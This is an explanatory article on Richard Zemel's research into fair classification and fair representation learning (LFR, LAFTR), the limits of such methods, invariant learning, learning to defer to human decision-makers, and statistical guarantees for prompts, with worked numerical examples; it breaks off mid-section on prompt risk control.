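# Richard Zemel on fair representation learning and trustworthy machine learning

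## Who Richard Zemel is, and what fair classification means

Richard Zemel is a computer scientist at Columbia University. He works on machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from examples. Much of his research is about how to keep automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, from depending unfairly on their sex, age or race. He received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 1994, according to Columbia Computer Science's *Richard Zemel* page. According to the CV in Columbia Engineering's *Richard Zemel*, he was back in Toronto as an assistant professor from 2000 and a full professor from 2009. While there he co-founded the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research, and became its first research director; a Vector Institute news release quotes him as research director before the first chief executive arrived. He moved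 to Columbia in 2021.

He directs ARNI, the AI Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence, at Columbia. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for it in May 2023, and the Defense Department is a funding partner, according to Columbia Engineering's *Team Led by Columbia University Wins $20M NSF Grant* (2023). The institute aims to connect AI and brain science so that each field can inform the other. Columbia Engineering's *AI on the Brain* describes an early project in which researchers set out to build a simulated rodent with a brain-inspired architecture and give it tasks that are trivial for rats but hard for AI systems. By spring 2026 a main concern was continual learning, the ability to learn new things without overwriting old ones. Young (2026), in *What AI Still Doesn’t Know*, describes ARNI work on using instructions to control what a model remembers from a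 stream of data.

Zemel's fairness research predates ARNI and goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which he wrote with Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi and Omer Reingold. The "awareness" in the title is a reply to the popular idea that a program will treat people fairly if it never learns which group they belong to.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Suppose a bank trains a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, here "approve" and "refuse") on its past loan decisions. If its loan officers used to refuse women whom they would have approved as men, those refusals count as correct answers in the training data, and the program learns to reproduce them. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Learning Fair Representations* that systems trained on historical data "will naturally inherit the past biases".

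Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting the protected attribute, the characteristic on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Deletion fails because other columns usually carry the same information. For example, fairness researchers constantly use the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996), also known as Adult, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset has a column for sex and another for "relationship", whose possible values include "Husband" and "Wife". Even if the sex column is deleted, the relationship column still reveals the sex of most of the married people.

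One could delete the relationship column too. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes roughly this test on the same data, with marital status as the attribute to protect. The relationship column was a close stand-in for marital status, so the researchers considered a model retrained without that column. The new model's predictions had little association with marital status overall. But one part of the model combined three other columns into a new stand-in that someone listing suspicious columns would be unlikely to think of: age 31 or under, one particular sex, and capital losses of no more than $1,882.50.

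Long records make the problem worse, because many weak clues can together reveal a trait such as sex. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One such clue is of little use alone. But if 100 independent clues each pointed to the right sex 55% of the time, a majority vote among them would be right about 84% of the time, and with 400 clues it would be right about 98% of the time. Real browsing habits overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but a browsing history contains many such clues.

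Ignoring group membership can also lead to bad decisions, even without ill will. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's most talented go into finance. An employer that hires economists without considering group membership will pick the wrong people from the minority. To treat both groups equally well, it needs to know which group each applicant belongs to.

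### Three definitions of fairness

If deletion is not enough, someone has to define what a fair result would look like. In an invented case, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. The groups' base rates, meaning the shares who would repay, are 60% and 30%. The table compares three lenders.

| Lender | Group | Approval rate | Repayers approved (true positive rate) | Defaulters approved (false positive rate) |
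|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | A | 60% | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| | B | 30% | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 of 70 (0%) |
| Bad faith | A | 30% | 30 of 60 (50%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| | B | 30% | 0 of 30 (0%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Even errors | A | 52% | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| | B | 31% | 24 of 30 (80%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |

**Demographic parity** (or statistical parity) requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate: P(approve | A) = P(approve | B). Only the bad-faith lender meets it. That lender approves 30% of each group, but in group B it approves people who will default and rejects everyone who would have repaid. A year later it can cite group B's defaults as a reason to stop lending to them. Dwork and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling prophecy, and they report a milder version from hiring, where some firms interview enough minority candidates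 but take less care to invite the strongest ones. A lender can also select poorly in group B without malice. Hardt and colleagues note that a lender with little data on group B may choose carefully in group A and more or less at random in group B.

Parity can make decisions less accurate even when a lender applies it in good faith. If the lender with perfect foresight again makes 90 loans but splits them evenly between the groups, it must refuse 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 15 in group B who will not. Pitassi and Zemel later listed both complaints in the slides for their 2019 lecture *Approaches to Fair Classification*, which describe parity as a coarse measure that is not about individuals and that may greatly reduce accuracy. One advantage of parity is that it does not use recorded outcomes, so it does not depend on those records being fair. Another is that, when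 parity holds exactly, a decision reveals nothing about the recipient's group.

**Equalized odds**, the definition that Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires both groups to have the same chance of approval among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and the same chance among people who would default (the false positive rate). The bad-faith lender fails this test by a wide margin. The lender with even errors passes, although its approval rates are 52% and 31%. The lender with perfect foresight also passes, even though it violates parity.

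*Classification* covers the two standing objections to equalized odds. The first is that when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier will generally have different error rates in different groups, so forcing the rates to match can mean doing worse for one group than necessary. The usual answer is that unequal error rates show who is harmed by the classifier's mistakes, and that a lender who has to report them has a reason to collect better data. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that equalized odds takes the recorded outcome as the truth about who deserved what. Repayment is a fairly solid fact, but an arrest or a manager's rating is much less so, and equalizing error rates against a biased record does not help anyone.

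**Individual fairness** requires that people who are similar for the task be treated similarly. The table cannot show whether a lender satisfies it, because the table only counts people and does not compare pairs of them to see how alike they are. If a repayer in group A and a repayer in group B are alike in every way that matters for a loan, the bad-faith lender violates individual fairness, since the first has an even chance of approval and the second has none.

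### "Fairness Through Awareness"

The 2011 paper puts individual fairness in a form a computer can enforce. Its setting is online advertising. A tracking company had been sorting visitors to a website into 66 market segments (one was "White Picket Fences", for people aged 25 to 44 with children and a median household income just over $50,000), and Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. Dwork and colleagues call the tracking company the data owner and trust it with people's data. They call Capital One, which makes the decisions, the vendor, and assume as little about it as they can. Pitassi and Zemel's slides describe the vendor as "unknown, untrusted, un-auditable". The data owner therefore has to build in fairness before giving the vendor anything.

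It does so with a randomised mapping M. For each person x, M gives a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, such as a 70% chance of the good credit card and a 30% chance of the ordinary one. The data owner also needs a measure of similarity, d(x, y), which is 0 for two people who are alike for the task and close to 1 for two who are very different. The fairness rule is then

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

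Here D is the distance between two sets of probabilities. The rule is a Lipschitz condition, meaning that outputs may differ no more than inputs do. With only two outcomes, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two people's chances. If x has a 70% chance of the good card and y is at distance 0.1 from x, then y's chance must lie between 60% and 80%.

The randomness matters because a yes-or-no rule has to draw a line somewhere, and two nearly identical people on either side of it get opposite answers. Probabilities can instead change gradually from one person to the next.

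Many mappings satisfy the rule, including the useless one that gives everybody the same chances. To choose among them, the vendor supplies a loss function L(x, a), the cost to it of giving person x outcome a. The data owner then looks for the mapping with the lowest average loss that still obeys the rule for every pair. Because both the loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient methods exist. (It can get large all the same: 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs.)

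Suppose a lender expects to gain $2,000 by approving x and to lose $1,000 by approving y, and the similarity measure puts the two at distance 0.1. Without the rule, the lender approves x, refuses y and expects $2,000. Under the rule, its best option is to approve x for certain and y with probability 0.9, which lowers the expected gain to $1,100, so fairness costs the lender $900. The rule still applies if the lender claims a bigger loss on y. If the vendor sees only the category that the mapping produced, anything it does next, random or not, also treats similar people similarly.

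Dwork and colleagues prove that, with the simple choice of D and distances of at most 1, the largest gap in approval rates that the rule permits between two groups equals their "Earthmover distance", the least average distance people would have to be moved to make one group's mix match the other's. In the table's example, if the measure puts two repayers or two defaulters at distance 0, and a repayer and a defaulter at distance 1, then turning group A's mix (60 and 40) into group B's (30 and 70) means moving 30% of the people a distance of 1. The largest gap is therefore 30 percentage points, exactly the gap that the lender with perfect foresight produces. Treating individuals fairly also brings parity when two groups have nearly the same mix, but not otherwise.

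In that second case the rule can fail to protect a group, and "Fairness Through Awareness" gives an example against its own proposal. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and the similarity measure splits everyone into a high-credit and a low-credit cluster, far apart. Nine-tenths of the minority fall into the low-credit cluster, along with an equal number from the majority. A hostile vendor can show that whole cluster an advertisement designed to drive people away. The vendor obeys the rule, because everyone in the cluster is treated identically, but gets rid of 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. For such cases the paper offers a variant, called fair affirmative action, that imposes parity between the groups and keeps the similarity rule inside each group, but gives up the strict guarantee for pairs of people from different groups.

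The framework depends almost entirely on d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the availability of such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They hope that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it would be public and open to argument. They also point out that lenders already use something similar in credit scores. That seems optimistic. Credit scores are built from the kind of history that fair classification is meant to correct for, and it is hard to see a regulator and a bank agreeing on how alike any two applicants are. Five years later, Hardt, who also worked on the earlier paper, wrote with Price and Srebro that a suitable measure can be difficult to come up with in practice, and they listed not needing one as an advantage of equalized odds.

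When Zemel and colleagues introduced LFR, their method for learning a fair recoding of people's data, in 2013, they named two obstacles to using the earlier framework. The first is that it assumes someone has already supplied the similarity measure, so the problem of fair classification becomes, to some extent, the problem of finding a fair measure. The second is more practical. The linear program produces probabilities only for the people on a given list, so a bank that solved it for last year's applicants could not use the result to assess a new applicant.

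## The view that fairness can be built into the representation of data

Zemel and colleagues dealt with both obstacles by having a program learn the recoding from examples. The recoded version of a person's data is called a representation, and a later model uses it in place of the original. The data owner prepares the representation and gives the vendor only that. If the recoding works, the vendor can still predict who will repay a loan but cannot tell men from women.

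### How LFR works

LFR describes each person by their closeness to a small set of prototypes. A prototype is an invented person with a value for every attribute, and the program learns what those values should be. For a person x, it measures the squared distance d to each prototype v and converts the distances into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called the softmax:

M_k = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

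Nearer prototypes get bigger shares. Suppose people have only one attribute, the person's value is x = 0.5, and the two prototypes are at 0 and 2. The squared distances are 0.25 and 2.25, so the formula gives the person the representation M = (0.88, 0.12).

The program then uses M to reconstruct the original value and predict the person's outcome. The reconstruction is a weighted average of the prototypes, 0.88 × 0 + 0.12 × 2 = 0.24, which is some way below the original 0.5. Each prototype also has a learned prediction w, here 0.2 and 0.9, so the person's predicted chance of a positive outcome is 0.88 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.28.

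Training moves the prototypes and adjusts their predictions to make one total as small as possible:

L = Az·Lz + Ax·Lx + Ay·Ly

- **Lz, unfairness:** Σ_k |average M_k in group A − average M_k in group B|. It is zero when both groups have the same average share in every prototype.
- **Lx, lost information:** Σ_n (x_n − x̂_n)², where x̂ is the rebuilt value. The person above adds (0.5 − 0.24)², or about 0.07.
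- **Ly, wrong predictions:** Σ_n [−y_n log ŷ_n − (1 − y_n) log(1 − ŷ_n)], where y is the recorded outcome (1 or 0) and ŷ the prediction. The person above adds about 1.3 if the outcome was positive and 0.3 if it was negative.

The data owner chooses the weights Az, Ax and Ay. A larger Az increases fairness but worsens performance on the other two aims.

Lz is computed only from the representation, but it also constrains the predictions. Each prediction is a sum of the shares in M, weighted by w, so two groups with the same average M have the same average prediction, whatever the values of w.

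The formula for M works for any new applicant, which removes the second obstacle. LFR partly removes the first, the missing similarity measure, by learning how much weight to give each attribute in the distance. It learns these weights separately for each group, so an attribute can matter more in one group than in the other, and the data owner must therefore know which group a new applicant belongs to. On the Adult census data, the attribute whose weight differed most between women and men was "never married".

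### The 2013 tests

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three data sets.

| Data set | People | Protected attribute | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | Age | Good or bad credit |
| Adult income | 45,222 | Sex | Income above $50,000 |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Age (over 65) | Any days in hospital that year |

They compared LFR with plain logistic regression, with logistic regression that has a penalty for prejudice, and with Fair Naive Bayes, which relabels some training examples until both groups have the same share of positives. LFR brought the gap in positive decisions close to zero on all three data sets while keeping fairly high accuracy. Fair Naive Bayes did well on Adult but considerably worse on the much larger Health data. LFR also scored best on consistency, which measures whether people get predictions similar to those of their nearest neighbours.

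These fairness scores mean little without the accuracy scores. A program that answered "no" for everybody would have no gap and perfect consistency, and on the Adult dataset it would be right about 75% of the time.

To check whether M still revealed the protected attribute, they trained a linear predictor to guess the attribute from M. Its accuracy fell a long way towards 50%, the level of random guessing. They also compared the groups' average shares for each prototype, and the largest gap on the Adult dataset was 0.27 percentage points.

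In the last test, which was about reuse, Zemel and his colleagues removed age from the Adult records, trained LFR with income as the outcome, and then used the learned representation, M, to predict age. Compared with a prediction from the raw records, accuracy dropped by less than 7%, and the gap between the sexes shrank by more than 97%. Though limited to one extra task, this was the first sign that a representation could stay fair in a use it was not trained for.

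### LAFTR: training against an adversary

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) replaced the prototypes with neural networks. In its method, LAFTR, an encoder network turns a person's data into a list of numbers, and a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the protected attribute from that list. Training alternates between the two, changing the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse and then changing the adversary to make them better. A classifier and a decoder serve the same purposes as Ly and Lx, keeping the representation useful.

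The adversary's score is the share of group A that it identifies correctly, plus the share of group B that it identifies correctly, minus 1. Blind guessing scores 0 and identifying everyone correctly scores 1. Because both groups count equally, the adversary cannot score well by always guessing the larger group.

This score limits the gap in approval rates that any vendor can produce. For example, the lender with even errors from the earlier table approves 52% of group A and 31% of group B. An adversary could copy that lender, guessing "A" for everyone the lender approves and "B" for everyone it refuses. The adversary would be right about 52% of group A and 69% of group B, for a score of 0.52 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.21, which equals the gap in approval rates. An adversary can copy any vendor's rule this way, so the best possible adversary must score at least as high as the widest gap any vendor could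 produce. If it scores 0.05, no vendor can produce a gap of more than five percentage points, even one that is trying to discriminate.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome. Its score is the sum of how well it separates the groups among people with positive outcomes and among those with negative ones. The best possible score is then an upper bound on the sum of the gaps between the groups in false positive and false negative rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker standard that equalizes only one kind of error, so its score uses just one of the two outcomes. On the Adult dataset, the objective designed for a given definition of fairness tended to give the best accuracy when unfairness was low. Results were less consistent at other levels of unfairness, which Madras and colleagues attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

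They tested reuse more thoroughly than the 2013 paper had. They trained an encoder on Heritage Health records for equalized odds between patients above and below 70, with an index of mortality risk as the outcome. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a certain kind of condition. On average, these classifiers were about 20% less unfair than classifiers trained on the raw data, but they lost slightly more accuracy than the other transfer methods did. LAFTR was the fairest of five methods on seven of the ten tasks. The combined gap in error rates fell from 0.419 to 0.199 on the claims category coded NEUMENT, but only from 0.510 to 0.439 on METAB3. A network trained with a fairness penalty on the original task was, on average, about as unfair on the new tasks as one trained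 without a penalty.

The equalized-odds ceiling holds only for the outcome used in training, so nothing guaranteed these ten results.

### Can a vendor still recover the protected attribute?

Lz compares group averages, which can match even when each person's group is easy to identify. Suppose everyone in group A has M = (0.5, 0.5), while half of group B has (1, 0) and the other half has (0, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so Lz is zero, yet a vendor who sees M can identify every person's group. If the two prototypes have predictions of 0.2 and 0.9, everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.9. A vendor who approves scores above 0.6 refuses all of group A and approves half of group B.

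The 2013 checks could not have detected this, because a linear predictor gives both groups in the example the same average prediction, and the prototype-by-prototype comparison also uses averages.

A simple repair is for the data owner to draw one prototype at random for each person, using the shares in M as probabilities, and pass on only the result. In the example, both groups then get each prototype half the time, and the vendor learns nothing about group membership. The drawbacks are that a person's description now depends partly on chance and loses some useful detail.

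LAFTR's adversary receives individual representations, so it could detect the pattern. But the ceiling depends on the best possible adversary, and training produces only the best one that a particular network found. Madras and colleagues trained a new network to predict the age group from LAFTR's output. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% to 78.7% with the rival representations. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time. The network therefore recovered little information about age group, but a stronger one might have recovered more.

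Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran eight methods on six data sets, fitting about 225,000 models. They then looked for stronger models that could recover the protected attribute from the representations, using another 110,000 fits of automated machine learning, which searches through many kinds of model for the best. With LFR and with an adversarial method close to LAFTR, the search beat random guessing at many or all fairness settings. Methods that add randomness or round their output to a few values hid the attribute much better, and at high fairness settings the search did little better than guessing.

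The review also offers a theorem to explain the pattern. If every layer of a network gives different people different outputs, no information is lost, including information about the protected attribute. Real networks can lose information because some layers give different people the same output and computers round numbers, and the information that remains may be hard to extract. Even so, the experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Cerrato and colleagues count LFR among the methods without randomness, so their result is not evidence against drawing a prototype at random and, if anything, supports it.

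Newer methods have the same problem. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a method that divides a representation into a "fair" part and a "sensitive" part. On features from the image model CLIP, a linear probe predicted the protected attribute from the fair part with 50–64% accuracy, where 50% is chance. A non-linear probe recovered the attribute in every setting.

### What does parity cost in accuracy?

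Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that exact parity has a minimum price when base rates differ. Let p_A and p_B be the base rates, and q the approval rate that both groups share under parity. A lender that approves a share q of a group in which a share p would repay must be wrong about at least |p − q| of its members. So:

error in A ≥ |p_A − q|

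error in B ≥ |q − p_B|

error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − q| + |q − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|

In the loan example, where the base rates are 60% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. The far-sighted lender that split its 90 loans evenly made 15 mistakes per 100 people in each group, which is exactly the minimum total, and no better representation could reduce it.

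How much this matters depends on how good the original predictions were. In Zhao and Gordon's copy of the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn above the threshold, so the minimum is 19.7 points. Zhao and Gordon trained a network with an adversary and increased the weight on the adversary's part of the loss.

| Weight on adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
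|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The uncorrected network was already well above the minimum. Reducing the gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 added less than one point to the overall error. Reducing it by another 0.4 points added 3.5 more. On this evidence, approximate parity adds little error, but closing the small gap that remains adds much more. The theorem also permits lower error under approximate parity, because the minimum falls by the size of any remaining gap.

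Zhao and Gordon also show that making the groups' representations alike will bring their error rates together if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups and the outcomes are not too noisy. On Adult, however, the difference between men's and women's error rates barely shrank, from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 with it at full strength.

A more basic reply is that "error" here means disagreement with records that may be unfair, so some of the accuracy may be lost only because the model no longer copies them. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that a representation must perform worse if it removes sensitive information that ordinary training would have kept, but the proof assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data. A lender that distrusts its old records has no reason to accept that assumption, but one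 that trusts them must accept some loss of performance if it removes this information.

Zemel and colleagues had raised a version of this worry at the end of the 2013 paper, where they noted that the outcome being predicted, such as success at university, may really be more common in one group. LFR could handle this with quotas that differ between groups, but they called for a framework that forces neither equality nor quotas. LAFTR's equalized-odds version is a partial answer, since a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates.

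### Can one representation serve every task?

The 2013 paper claimed that a good representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". In *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues quote that sentence and call the goal "basically a futile effort".

Their argument about demographic parity starts from the fact that any rule that approves some people and refuses others must approve some members of one group and refuse some members of the other. If only those people apply at a particular bank branch, the rule approves every applicant from the first group and none from the second. So whatever the representation, some pool of applicants will make the vendor's decisions grossly unequal, unless the representation contains so little information that the vendor has to treat everyone the same.

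Changing the task can break a representation's guarantee of equalized odds, even if the people stay the same. Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction of both loan repayment and car accidents. A hostile lender could then use the accident predictor to decide on loans. To guarantee equalized odds on both tasks, the accident predictor must have equal error rates across groups when judged against repayment, and so must the repayment predictor when judged against accidents. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for two different tasks, both conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates on each task.

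They also concede that a representation can guarantee demographic parity for every task if the data owner knows the pool of applicants and the pool does not change. Banks rarely have such a pool, since applicants differ between branches and from year to year. But the proof that parity cannot be guaranteed in every case relies on a pool chosen to make the rule as unfair as possible, so it does not show how quickly fairness declines under ordinary changes. LAFTR's ten tasks do not show this either, because they came from the same body of patients as its training data.

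Later work mostly offers weaker guarantees. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives approximate guarantees for several definitions of group fairness at once, which become exact only when groups have equal base rates. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) addresses the problem that LAFTR and most other methods estimate their upper limits on unfairness from training data, and these estimates may not hold for new people.

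### Where the method stands in 2026

Researchers now use LFR mainly as a baseline, and newer methods usually outperform it. In *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, LFR's equalized-odds gap on the CelebA photographs was 0.062, against 0.036 for fair normalizing flows, a method built on reversible networks. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) calls those flows the state of the art and reports that its own method matches or beats them without needing the protected attribute at the time of use. Researchers also still use LAFTR as a baseline, for example in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026).

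In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) applied the adversarial idea to a larger model, one that can make predictions on a new table without further training. On census income data from Alabama, its representations gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than LFR's. They also measured how well a probe could recover sex, race or age, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's average score fell from 0.783 on the raw data to 0.542 at the strongest fairness setting. At a milder setting, the score for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805.

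Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) object in *KINDER* to defining success as the failure of one chosen adversary. Their method transforms the representation, computes a set of averages for each group, and deletes the directions in which those averages differ. In a test of predicting people's occupations from short biographies, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.9%, and the widest gap in true positive rates for any occupation fell from 47.3 points to 41.5, which is an improvement but still a very large gap. The guarantee covers only the chosen averages, which are a richer set than LFR's but open to the same kind of objection.

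Cerrato and colleagues doubt that a company making its own decisions needs fair representations. Simpler methods that correct the decisions directly are easier to understand, and all eight methods in their review were about equally good at producing fair decisions. In their view, the only unique advantage of fair representations is that they suit the split between data owner and vendor that Zemel started from. But a leak also does the most damage in that arrangement, because the data owner cannot take the data back. Anyone using fair representations this way should choose a version that adds randomness or rounds its output, and attack it with the strongest models available before releasing anything.

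## The view that a model should be reliable under change and show its limits

When the applicants or the task change, the guarantees of a fair representation can fail, and so can a model's accuracy. Researchers call such a change distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Zemel and his students have tried to train models that remain reliable under these shifts. They have also developed systems that pass hard cases to a person, and methods that put an upper limit on how badly a model is likely to perform.

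### Right answers for the wrong reason

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the program could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. The link between the token and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere.

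The review, which Zemel co-wrote as a joint senior author, defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from a different source. Models are usually tested on a randomly chosen part of the original data, which cannot expose a shortcut because it contains the same spurious correlation. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps either.

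Some unfair decisions have the same cause. The review cites an Amazon hiring tool that was trained on past decisions and favoured men. The tool could infer an applicant's sex from clues such as the name of a women's college.

### Finding the groups on which a model is inconsistent

One defence is to divide the training data into environments, such as one per hospital, and look for features that have the same meaning in all of them. In symbols, a representation Φ(x) should satisfy

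E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂] for every value h,

where y is the outcome and e₁ and e₂ are two environments. If the representation is a single risk score, patients who score 70% should turn out to have pneumonia equally often in both hospitals.

This approach, called invariant learning, normally needs someone to supply the environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposed EIIL, a method that finds them automatically. EIIL first trains an ordinary model and freezes it. It then splits the training examples into the two groups that make the frozen model break the consistency rule as badly as possible. Finally, it trains a new model to satisfy the rule across both groups.

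Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of birds with water in the background and 100 with land. Waterbirds appear in 95 of the water photographs and landbirds in 95 of the land photographs, with the other kind of bird in the remaining 5 of each. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. EIIL can put the 190 photographs in which bird and background match into one group and the 10 in which they conflict into another. A water background then always means a waterbird in the first group and a landbird in the second. The bird's shape means the same thing in both groups, so training on them encourages the new model to use shape.

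Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on four data sets.

| Test and measure | Ordinary training | EIIL | Groups supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, overall accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Bird photographs, accuracy in worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Toxic online comments, accuracy in worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Altered Adult census data, overall accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | – |

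In the digits test, colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a model that recognised every shape correctly could score only 75%. EIIL came close to 75% and did better than training with the hand-made environments, in both of which colour usually predicted the label. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) later reused EIIL on coloured digits and also found that inferred environments could improve on hand-made ones. On the bird photographs, accuracy rose in the worst group, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%.

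When the environments are demographic groups, fairness researchers call the consistency rule group sufficiency. It requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If applicants with a score of 70% repay 80% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B, the score understates group A's reliability and overstates group B's. A lender often cannot check this because it may have no data on applicants' race or no way to collect it. EIIL can search for groups in which a score's meaning differs, even if nobody has specified the groups beforehand.

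Creager and colleagues built the census test around this problem by altering the Adult data so that subgroups defined by race and sex predicted income one way in training and the opposite way in the test. Without information on which attributes were sensitive, EIIL reached 78.8% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for a rival method that also works without group labels. Its scores were also better calibrated, meaning they were closer to how often the outcome occurred.

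EIIL depends on the first model having relied on a misleading feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in the digits test. When it was above 20%, the first model relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as the hand-made environments. When it was below 10%, the first model relied on shape, so ordinary training did well and EIIL failed. Its split then made shape, the feature the new model needed, look like the inconsistent one.

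Someone who does not know what the first model relied on therefore cannot be sure that EIIL will help. Checking accuracy in the worst-performing group would show whether it does, but that requires the group labels EIIL is meant to work without. In the test on online comments, Creager and colleagues used such labels to tune every method, including their own. They also cite a benchmark study in which no invariant learning method consistently beat ordinary training after careful and fair tuning.

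### Passing a case to a person

No training method removes every weakness, so a model also needs a way to decline a case. In the standard approach, rejection learning, a model passes on the cases it is unsure about and pays a fixed penalty for each. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores how well the person who receives the case will do. They proposed learning to defer, which trains the model on the errors of the model and the person together:

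Rejection: L = Σ [(1 − s)·ℓ(y, m) + s·γ]

Deferral: L = Σ [(1 − s)·ℓ(y, m) + s·ℓ(y, h)]

Here y is the true outcome, m is the model's prediction and h is the person's. The function ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, and s is 1 if the model passes the case and 0 if it decides. The two formulas differ only in the last term, where deferral replaces the fixed penalty γ with the person's error. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case.

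One example in the paper is a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, while the doctor is even worse at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would make 30 errors on 100 unpigmented cases and the doctor would make 40, while on 100 pigmented cases the model would make 10 and the doctor 2. The model alone would make 40 errors in total. If it passes the unpigmented cases, which it is less sure of, to the doctor, the total rises to 40 + 10 = 50. A model that has learned to defer keeps the unpigmented cases and passes the pigmented ones to the doctor, which lowers the total to 30 + 2 = 32.

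The same reasoning applies to fairness. If the doctor is biased against one group, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. Madras and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises departures from equalized odds in the whole system's decisions. They note that no system can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration except in trivial cases. A designer therefore generally cannot achieve both this kind of fairness and the kind EIIL is designed to achieve.

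They tested deferral on COMPAS, a set of records about whether defendants reoffended, and on the Heritage Health data. They simulated the human decision-makers with other models that had extra information. On COMPAS, the simulated judge had a 24% error rate, compared with 29% for an ordinary model. Deferral gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than rejection, both with this judge and with one they made strongly biased.

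In another version, Madras and colleagues made the judge unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The deferring model then passed the judge more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones. The judge was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two beat either alone.

The simulation is the main weakness of this evidence. The simulated judge was given information about whether the defendant later committed a violent offence, which no real judge could know and which gives away the answer in those cases. The method also assumes that the person doesn't change. A new doctor, or the same doctor with a heavier workload, may have different weaknesses from those the model learned to work around, which would be a distribution shift in the human part of the system.

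### Statistical guarantees for language models

A language model's answers depend on its prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question. Developers usually choose the prompt with the best average score on a set of test questions. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, offer a way to choose one with a guarantee. The user picks a measure of risk R, a maximum acceptable level α and a tolerated chance of failure δ. The method returns a set of prompts P̂ that satisfies

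P(R(p) ≤ α for every prompt p in P̂) ≥ 1 − δ.

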